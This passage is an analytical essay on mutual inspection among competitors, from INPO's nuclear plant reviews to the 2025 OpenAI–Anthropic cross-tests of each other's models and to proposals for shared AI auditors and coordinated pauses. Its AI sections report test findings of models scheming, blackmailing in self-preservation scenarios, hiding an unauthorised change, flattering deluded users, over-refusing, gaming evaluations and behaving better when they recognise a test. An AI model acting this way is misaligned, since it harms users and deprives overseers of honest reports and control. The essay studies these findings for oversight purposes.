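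Matching also cannot show how many warheads exist elsewhere, just as measuring declared cans of uranium could not reveal undeclared ones. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype for tracking declared warheads without disclosing sensitive operational data. It uses cryptographic commitments, which let a country fix the contents of its records without showing them and prevent it from secretly changing them later. But the system would not expose a warhead that the country had left out of its records from the start.

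Similar limits would apply if an AI developer wanted to prove that it was running the same model that outside evaluators had tested. It could give the evaluators a hash of the model's weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. Signed records from its AI chips might then help show that the running model had the same hash. The weights would stay secret. But a match would not make up for poor testing of the original model, and the developer could still be running an untested model elsewhere.

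## American nuclear operators review their competitors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that the operators of American nuclear plants set up in 1979 and still fund, runs teams of engineers who review those plants. Many of the engineers come from other power companies, but they can still watch the staff at work, read the maintenance records and question the managers. This gives them more access than warhead inspectors, who have to reach a conclusion without seeing inside the warhead. INPO tells the head of each company how its plants did but doesn't tell the public.

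### Why the operators wanted to be inspected

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. One of INPO's founders later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that by April and May many in the industry saw that they needed a way to "help each other focus on safety". Another accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power and lead to new restrictions on every plant, including the well-run ones.

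The operators also had a financial reason to worry about each other. Devanney, a blogger and critic of the NRC, points out that the Price-Anderson Act, the law on compensation for nuclear accidents, had effectively made them each other's insurers.

Rees studied what followed in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on well over a hundred interviews. He describes safety practice before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the power it could have produced and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. But operators had other reasons to improve, including pressure from the NRC and the cost of lost power, so these figures don't measure how much INPO contributed.

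### What a review involves

INPO reviews each plant about every two years. In 2007 a team had 15 to 20 members, including senior reactor operators and other specialists from different companies. They looked at operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training, and watched the plant's operators in simulator exercises. Visits on a single subject, such as steam generators, typically took a week of preparation and a week on site.

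The reviewers compare what they see with criteria that INPO writes with its members and that are often stricter than the law. Many of the reviewers are on loan. In its part of NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026, INPO says employees on loan for 18 to 24 months make up about a third of its technical staff. It also expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

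A reviewer on loan from another plant knows from experience where problems are likely to be, and can use good ideas from the review at her own plant. She may also go easy on a company whose staff will soon review her plant. INPO's permanent staff have less reason to be lenient. The operators pay their salaries through membership dues, but unlike the polluting plants in Gujarat under the old system, a nuclear plant can't choose its own reviewers.

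INPO grades each plant from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a substantially reduced safety margin. The grades grew out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives, for which INPO had assessed every plant's overall performance. INPO gives the grade privately to the company's chief executive at the end of the review, often with comments too subjective for the written report.

A bad review can raise a company's insurance premiums, because INPO's members allow it to share their reports with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a collective insurer that operators belong to. If a company won't fix a serious problem, INPO can go to the company's board and eventually suspend the company's membership, which would make insurance hard to get. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

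INPO's members must not pass the reports to outsiders or use them for commercial advantage. INPO argues that employees would be less frank if they expected outsiders to misuse what they said. That is plausible, and the operator gets a better review as a result. But people who live near a plant cannot find out whether its last grade was a 1 or a 4. The NRC can learn more, because INPO encourages plants to let the agency read the results on site. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the company first and makes sure the NRC finds out if the company doesn't report it.

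### Peach Bottom

INPO had been warning the Philadelphia Electric Company about its Peach Bottom plant for more than two years when the NRC shut the plant down in 1987. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted this history in a letter to the chairman of a committee of the company's board. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984, INPO's reviewers found that the plant's performance was declining. A year later they gave the plant a grade of 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". Pate thought the managers' response was defensive. In late 1986 INPO noted some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

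On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's investigators then heard allegations that nearly every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months, and some had played video games.

INPO took its case to the board only after the shutdown. In August 1987, Pate briefed the board committee at its request. He said the company's approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and any improvements were unlikely to last. The next review, in September, returned Peach Bottom to a rating of 5. When INPO presented its findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

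In December the company's chief operating officer strongly resisted letting INPO read the interviews from the internal investigation, but gave in when Pate insisted. The interviews suggested that the misconduct was worse than the company had told INPO, and included one account of everyone in the control room being asleep at once.

Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, after INPO's criticism became public, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The NRC did not vote to allow a restart until 1989. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

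INPO correctly identified weak management early, but two years of private warnings did not fix it. INPO's later pressure probably helped force changes in top management, but by then the plant was closed and losing money, so the effect of INPO's criticism is hard to separate from that of the NRC's order.

INPO's reviewers also seem to have missed the worst of the misconduct. They raised the plant's grade less than five months before the shutdown, and Pate's chronology includes no earlier visit when they caught anyone asleep. Many of the problems occurred on the overnight shift, and operators had an obvious reason to stay awake when they knew reviewers were in the plant.

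### Davis-Besse

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a deep cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO called this a "defining moment" for the industry and blamed it partly on the plant's safety culture. It told every American plant to discuss the case with its managers, and in 2003 it began special visits to check for this kind of corrosion. Leaks of this type had caused notable problems since the early 1980s.

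INPO does not publish its reviews, so outsiders cannot look up what it told Davis-Besse's owner before 2002. But INPO wrote in September 2007 that it had not given any plant a 5, the lowest grade, for over a decade. Davis-Besse therefore did not receive a 5 in at least the four years before workers found the cavity, although its safety margin must have been shrinking as the acid ate into the lid. INPO may still have given it a poor grade or warned about its management.

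Any inspector will miss something, so one missed danger doesn't make the reviews unreliable. To find out how often INPO gives good grades to badly run plants, an outsider would need the grades for many plants and a record of what later went wrong at each. INPO's confidentiality rules prevent the public from making that calculation.

### A programme without outside checks

The American chemical industry had a similar reputation problem. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In polls, most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

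Responsible Care had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. A member had to reduce its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Members also assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. It used the emissions that factories had to report to the US government from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

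They first added up each facility's yearly emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones. They then estimated how much a facility of the same size and type would normally emit in that year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below this estimate. A company's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by size. A fall in the score from one year to the next counted as an improvement.

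King and Lenox found that, after adjusting for differences such as size and starting score, members' scores improved by 0.045 less per year than non-members' scores (standard error 0.014). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest, and over six years would add up to about a third of a standard deviation in companies' scores.

Members may have differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture, so King and Lenox also compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left. The estimate was again negative (−0.070), but its standard error was 0.040, so it could be due to chance. The 95% range runs from about −0.15 to +0.01, so any benefit was probably small. However, this comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement than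 that it slowed them down.

Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. This may be because the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. Or members may have reported their emissions more fully from the start, which would have made them look dirtier and could have distorted the comparison.

Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to join. A company with a poor record had more to gain from a respectable label, and nobody outside checked whether the company had earned it.

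King and Lenox suggest that INPO did better because it had enforceable sanctions behind it. They cite Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant itself and ordered it shut down. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so comparing the two programmes cannot show how much the sanctions mattered.

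In 2002 an official of the chemical association said it had replaced its old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### What AI developers would lack

AI developers share the nuclear operators' main reason for reviewing each other, because a serious accident with one company's model could turn the public and legislators against all of them. Each therefore has some reason to look for its competitors' faults and tell them frankly in private, but also a reason to keep those faults from the public. King and Lenox point out that a trade association whose members share a reputation can protect them by changing what people think instead of fixing the problem.

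AI developers compete much more directly than nuclear operators, which mostly sold power in their own regions when they founded INPO. When Peach Bottom closed, its owner bought replacement power and kept its customers. If an AI developer had to withdraw a model, its customers could switch to a competitor within days. A competitor might therefore welcome a small accident, though not one large enough to damage the whole industry.

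Competition would also make it harder for AI developers to lend staff as reviewers. A nuclear engineer who learns a better maintenance procedure during a review does the host little harm, but an AI researcher could take the host's training methods back to a competitor. An AI version of INPO would therefore probably need more permanent staff. Antitrust law would also limit what its members could agree to.

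American reactors are also mostly of two basic types, so an engineer from one plant can recognise a fault at another, and INPO can turn one plant's accident into a checklist for the rest. AI developers use similar techniques but keep many details secret and replace their models often, so their reviewers would have fewer proven criteria to work with.

AI developers in the United States don't need an operating licence that a regulator could suspend, and they have no jointly owned insurer that adjusts their premiums based on their reviews. A developer could ignore a private grade of 5 without losing anything, unless its customers or a government had made a good grade a condition of doing business.

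INPO may be losing some of this support. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that NRC chair Ho Nieh calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans that include fewer government inspections. If the NRC reduces its oversight because the reviews work well, operators may have less reason to act on the reviews' findings.

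Several new reactor companies are also hesitating to join. Of the nine companies in a government programme to test advanced designs, only one belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers in April 2026. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. AI developers might be just as reluctant to accept intrusive reviews from competitors while they don't know what their governments will require.

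## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Both published their findings on 27 August. The researchers could only send text to a competitor's models and read the replies, whereas reviewers from the nuclear industry could walk around a competitor's plant and question its managers.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested four models that powered ChatGPT at the time: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models could answer with or without this step. All six models are now old, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the reports came out, so the scores are of historical interest.

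### What each side could reach

Both teams tested the models through the API, the interface that outside programmers normally pay to use. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models that would have blocked the test questions. The results therefore apply to the models themselves rather than to products such as ChatGPT, which can add further instructions and filters.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) gives Anthropic's account. Anthropic's researchers had to leave out any test that relied on a model's private reasoning, because OpenAI's API did not let them read it. They also did not test o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because their tools did not suit its interface. OpenAI, by contrast, could read at least some of Claude's reasoning, and quoted it.

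### OpenAI's tests of Claude

OpenAI (2025) first tested whether models follow the instructions of the business that deploys them when a user asks for something else, as they normally should. The business gives these standing instructions in a "system message". One test hid a password in the system message and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. In longer conversations that pressed the models to break the standing instructions, the Claude models did slightly better than o3 and beat OpenAI's other models by a wider margin.

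Human testers had found those conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI then replayed them unchanged against Claude. Conversations chosen because one company's models failed in them will tend to make another company's models look good.

The next tests used jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, such as translating it or putting it in code. The Claude models resisted most of these attempts but scored somewhat below o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions in the past tense. For example, both answered one about how people used to promote racism.

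After checking many cases by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading errors accounted for most of the apparent difference between Claude and its own reasoning models. In one test, a landlord who despised certain tenants asked how to hide this from them. Sonnet 4 refused, and the automatic grader counted that as a success. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, and explained the landlord's duties under fair housing law, but the grader counted its response as a failure.

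OpenAI also asked factual questions with web browsing turned off, to see how often the models hallucinated, or stated false things as fact. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also gave more false ones. In a second set of questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and both Claude models. If one model answers 30 out of 100 questions and another answers 90, and each gets half of its answers right, the second gives three times as many correct answers and three times as many false ones. Which is better depends on what the user needs.

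The last group of tests measured scheming, such as breaking a promise or lying about what the model had done. OpenAI had built 13 simulated jobs with Apollo Research, an outside evaluation organisation. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a restricted tool, and later found that using it would give a much better result. OpenAI ran each job 100 times and averaged the rates of scheming. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than off, and o4-mini was similarly weak. Overall, the two companies' models performed almost the same.

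This average doesn't show how scheming is distributed across jobs. A model that schemed in 91 of 100 runs of one job and never in the other twelve would score 7%, the same as a model that schemed in 7 of 100 runs of every job. OpenAI therefore also counted the jobs in which each model never or rarely schemed. Even a perfect record on a job is limited evidence, because a model that schemes 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without scheming.

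### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic used Claude to do most of its testing. A version of Opus 4 that does not refuse requests played the part of users in thousands of long simulated conversations, and the ordinary Opus 4 scored the replies. Staff also read some of the transcripts.

The worst results were for misuse. When the system message encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users plan attacks on sporting events, make drugs and bombs, and shop for nuclear materials. A plain request was usually enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things, but less fully and only when given a more elaborate excuse. Both o3 and Sonnet 4 were more careful, though o3 refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4.

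All the models except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Sometimes a model urged a user with apparent delusions to get help, then encouraged the delusions a few messages later. This was most common with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. But when a simulated cancer patient said that an oncologist was poisoning them, o3 gave detailed advice on collecting evidence and never suggested that the patient might be mistaken.

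Anthropic tested for self-preservation with fictional scenarios that gave a model the opportunity and a motive to commit blackmail. o3 chose blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for those two models, so their figures are not comparable with the others. In the standard version, GPT-4.1 behaved harmfully about as often as Anthropic's Sonnet models. Bowman and colleagues recommend reading these results only as proof that every model they tested would do such things under some prompts.

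They published no scores for their broader tests of deception and self-preservation. The Claude model that ran the conversations often failed to set up the complicated scenarios properly, and the one that scored them often lost track of what had happened in them.

### Why the scores do not rank the two companies

Both companies warned against precise comparisons. OpenAI pointed out that each company knew its own models far better than the other's. Anthropic considered its absolute scores meaningless because they depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, but it thought clear differences between models were usually real.

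The test conditions were also uneven. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a text-only set-up that it had designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI mostly tested Claude with reasoning switched on, while Anthropic's main comparison had it switched off.

Claude, which acted as the judge, might also have favored answers that resembled its own, even though it did not see which model it was scoring unless the model gave its name. There was no agreed measurement to check its scores against, as there was with the back-checks in Gujarat.

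A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI quotes reasoning from both Opus 4 and o3 that mentions the possibility of being tested. If a model behaves better in those cases, the tests will understate how often it misbehaves elsewhere. The control room staff at Peach Bottom had a similar reason to stay awake when reviewers were around. But the tests could also overstate the problem, because the scenarios were deliberately extreme and few users will ever create anything like them. The companies could not measure either effect, so nobody can convert a 9% blackmail rate into a probability for ordinary use.

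Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that two common methods, single-prompt tests and refusal rates, may not show how models behave in real situations. OpenAI's 2025 jailbreak and hallucination tests relied heavily on both.

### Praise from a competitor

Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini were "aligned as well or better than our own models overall". This finding is more credible because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest, and because the judge was Anthropic's own model and the set-up favoured Claude. OpenAI found Claude better at obeying standing instructions and corrected grading errors that had made Claude look worse.

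heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* reported that the two teams praised each other. Mutual courtesy could explain that praise. Each company knew that the other was writing about it, and they exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. Exchanging results is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it also gives each side a chance to ask for gentler wording, and readers cannot tell whether either did. Both companies also had an interest in showing that the industry could examine itself.

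Courtesy between the two companies explains the warm tone of their reports better than it explains the findings, which polite competitors could easily have left out. Anthropic reported that GPT-4.1 had given details of how to weaponise anthrax. OpenAI published reasoning in which Opus 4, caught making an unauthorised change, planned an explanation that would avoid admitting it. These criticisms did fairly little damage to either company, however, because OpenAI could reply that GPT-5 was already better, and Anthropic had released an improved Opus.

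Some of the praise may reflect the choice of tests rather than the merits of the models. OpenAI's test conversations about standing instructions came from attacks on its own models, and Anthropic built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. A company that tests a rival's models for the weaknesses of its own may well find fewer of them, even if it tests honestly. This cannot explain all the results, because OpenAI also developed most of its scheming tests against its own smaller models and still found no real difference between the companies.

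The favourable verdict on o3 also depended on the method. When Anthropic used a second automated tester, which looked for problems without a list of scenarios and ran 50 times on each model, o3 did no better than the Claude models. The most useful parts of the two reports are therefore the specific findings, which others could try to reproduce because the models were publicly available and Anthropic was releasing some of its test materials. But outsiders would have had to work with the normal filters on.

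### A model's behaviour and a company's practice

Based on these reports, either company could attest to how particular models from the other behaved, through the API, in a set of tests run in the summer of 2025. Such a statement would cover the results of the other company's safety training but would not cover how the company did the training, because neither team examined the other's data or methods.

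The researchers also did not check whether the other company protected its model weights, how its staff used models internally, or who could stop a release. A model could have refused every request for a bomb recipe in their tests while its developer kept the weights on a poorly protected server. Good test results are some evidence that a company takes safety seriously, since refusals take work to train. But a company could do that work to avoid bad publicity and neglect safety practices its customers can't see.

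The tests covered only models that customers could already use. A developer's staff can use a new model for weeks or months before its release, and a problem with the model could do harm in that time, before any competitor could test for it.

### Testing by permission

A few weeks before the reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tool, Claude Code, ahead of the launch of GPT-5, according to WIRED reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic's terms, quoted in TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*, forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products or train competing models without its approval. OpenAI replied that companies routinely test each other's systems to compare progress and improve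 safety, and pointed out that it had not restricted Anthropic's access.

Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. TechRepublic understood this to include OpenAI, but The Decoder wrote that Anthropic had not made clear whether OpenAI would qualify.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic cut off an OpenAI team's access to its models to punish OpenAI for its test results. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) reports that a different team had done the joint research. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the loss of access was unrelated to that research, and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

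Still, a developer may not be able to tell from API requests whether a competitor is testing safety or doing commercial research. WIRED reported that OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing, and how they handled self-harm and child sexual abuse material. OpenAI could use the same answers to judge how safe Claude was and how good its own next product needed to be. Under its terms, Anthropic decides which of these purposes a competitor is pursuing.

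This gives the subject power over its attester. Auditors in Gujarat depended on the polluting plants for their fees. Similarly, a competitor depends on the other developer for access, and knows that a harsh report may be its last. The threat of being shut out in return offers some protection, as it did for Argentina and Brazil, but if both developers shut each other out, customers and governments would get no reports. A treaty also required Argentina and Brazil to admit inspectors, while the 2025 tests were voluntary.

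The companies later considered a firmer arrangement. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported on talks about further mutual testing. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described continuing negotiations over a legally binding agreement under which each company would get API access to the other's commercially available models and keep none of the data. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the deal had reached the contract stage and then collapsed. A contract would have made it harder for either company to withdraw access on its own, but the proposed terms did not cover unreleased models.

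There is no public sign that the companies have repeated the 2025 exercise with later models. Bowman and colleagues had expected such exercises to remain a small part of their work, because they take a lot of organising and each team has to learn to use unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would achieve more.

Outside testers now make some of these comparisons. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a start-up, which measured how often models exploited flaws in a test to get a high score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, but it may still have a stake in the results because it has developed safety tests with Nvidia,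 whose models it assesses.

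## AI safety promises that depend on what rivals do

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, neither could see how the other protected its weights or decided whether to release a model. Yet both companies have written safety rules that become less strict depending on what their competitors do, so each has to judge its rivals largely from the outside.

### Rules that loosen when a competitor is careless or close behind

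OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level if it would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases the model. At the "Critical" level, where a model could create a new kind of danger, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development.

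OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might relax its own requirements if another developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause.

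OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the clause. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a competitor's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same request. But if every developer adopted the clause, all of them could drop to just above the standard of the most careless one. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it works only if OpenAI assesses that risk honestly.

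To use the exception, OpenAI would need evidence that the rival's model was dangerous and that its safeguards were weaker. Tests like those of 2025 could supply some of this evidence, but not the part about security or internal use. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement what would count as confirmation.

OpenAI would also make this judgment itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. All three would be assessing a competitor whose carelessness would let OpenAI release a product sooner. The public announcement offers some protection, because the rival could dispute it.

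OpenAI may change or drop the clause. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 version when it named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the extra safeguards the company must introduce as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that version 3.0 dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer that stops while an equally capable rival carries on may lose its influence over the industry without making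 anyone much safer.

Applying this rule requires evidence of the rival's capabilities. Released models give a rough idea, but a competitor may have been using a better one internally for months. Because the policy is Anthropic's own, the company judges how far ahead it is, and a low estimate would free it to continue.

An attester could help OpenAI apply its clause by reporting on a rival's safeguards without giving details of the rival's unreleased models. To apply its own clause, Anthropic would need to know how capable those models were, which is among the things a competitor least wants to disclose.

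### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. He was worried because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. An extra year or two before AI reached what he called critical levels could substantially reduce the risk, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026).

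The law firm Holland & Knight summarises his three steps:

1. Each developer gives independent evaluators ongoing access to its systems, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on development. They might limit the computing power used for training or the use of AI to improve AI, or require a model with a certain dangerous ability to pass safety checks before they develop it further.
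3. Democratic countries seek agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's.

The evaluators could supply much of the evidence needed for the later steps, since a developer is unlikely to respect a shared limit for long if it can't tell whether its competitors respect it too.

Three rivals responded within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators as well, in a post that Reece (2026) reproduces in *Pacing the frontier*. Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

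AI leaders did not all have the same thing in mind. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did only this could still use its new model to build the next one. Sharma notes that in July Musk had also suggested that competitors review each other's models before release. That would have gone further than the 2025 tests, which covered models already on sale. Hassabis had proposed that an industry-wide standards body do the testing.

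OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, as RBC-Ukraine reports in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. One aim is to keep cautious companies from losing business to reckless ones. At the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could adequately monitor its systems' behaviour.

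### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems "in unintended ways"
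- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that staff fix any problems
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports

The accord is voluntary. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and the strongest description of its force is "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards, but nobody is responsible for verifying that all six do what they agreed to.

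The outside auditors will assess whether each company's controls are "operating as intended". This attestation compares a company's practice with its own intentions, so two companies could both pass with very different safeguards. Under the four measures, the reports go to the company's own board committee, and no company has to show them to a competitor, a government or the public. OpenAI therefore could not use the accord to find out whether a rival's safeguards were comparable to its own. The four measures also set no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

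### One auditor for several competitors

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) had already described a stronger arrangement, in which evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and the other developers stop work on similar models. They all resume only after the developer has investigated the problem and put adequate safeguards in place.

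Alaga and Schuett compare four ways to coordinate a pause among AI developers. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with each other, hire the same auditor, or obey a law that requires them to pause. Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pauses, but that a shared auditor comes close to the best balance between usefulness and feasibility.

Under the "mutual auditor" version, each developer signs an agreement with the same outside auditor. Each developer agrees to let the auditor test all its frontier models and tell the other developers if one fails. If any participant's model fails, all of them promise to pause related training, new releases and research publication until the auditor allows them to resume. They also promise to restrict access to similar models that customers already use.

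Suppose Developer A's new model can break into well-defended computer networks. The auditor tells A to stop training it and notifies B and C, which pause their own similar models. B and C don't need to see A's model or test results, but they need to trust the auditor, since a false alarm could cost each of them millions or billions of dollars.

Using the same tests and thresholds for every developer makes the results easier to compare and prevents developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat could. An auditor with several clients depends less on any one of them, though the clients could still replace it if they all found it too strict.

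Alaga and Schuett also consider letting each developer choose its own auditor. Different tests might catch different dangers, but the auditors could disagree about what counts as failure. A developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause so that it could catch up, and a leading developer might want to trigger one to hold back its competitors. These motives are a reason not to let developers decide whether to trigger a pause.

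A shared auditor must also check that the model it tested is the one customers get. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outside evaluators examined differed from the one OpenAI released. They suggest comparing hashes of the weights, a check the auditor would have to repeat after every update. A developer might also train its models to pass the auditor's tests without making them safer.

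### How likely a breach must be to come to light

A developer in such a pact has to decide whether to keep to it. Suppose that keeping it is worth 3 to the developer, secretly breaking it is worth 5, and breaking it and getting caught is worth 1. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, breaking the pact is worth on average:

5(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 5 − 4*p*

At a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected payoff is 4.2 for cheating and 3 for not cheating, so a developer that cares only about these payoffs will cheat. The two choices are equally good when 5 − 4*p* = 3, or *p* = 50%, and cheating is better whenever the chance of detection is lower than that.

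The required chance changes with the stakes:

| Keeping the pact | Undetected breach | Detected breach | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 5 | −3 | 25% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 75% |

A heavier penalty can make up for weaker inspections, which is why Alaga and Schuett suggest contractual penalties large enough, and tied closely enough to revenue, to make a breach very expensive. But as AI becomes more valuable, so will a secret lead, and the same inspections may no longer be enough.

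A breach counts as detected here only if it leads to consequences. If the auditor notices 80% of breaches but the other developers act on only half of its reports, the effective chance of detection is 40%, and a developer still gains by cheating. However, an auditor with only a 30% chance of catching a breach on each visit has a 51% chance of catching it in two visits, provided the results of the two visits are independent.

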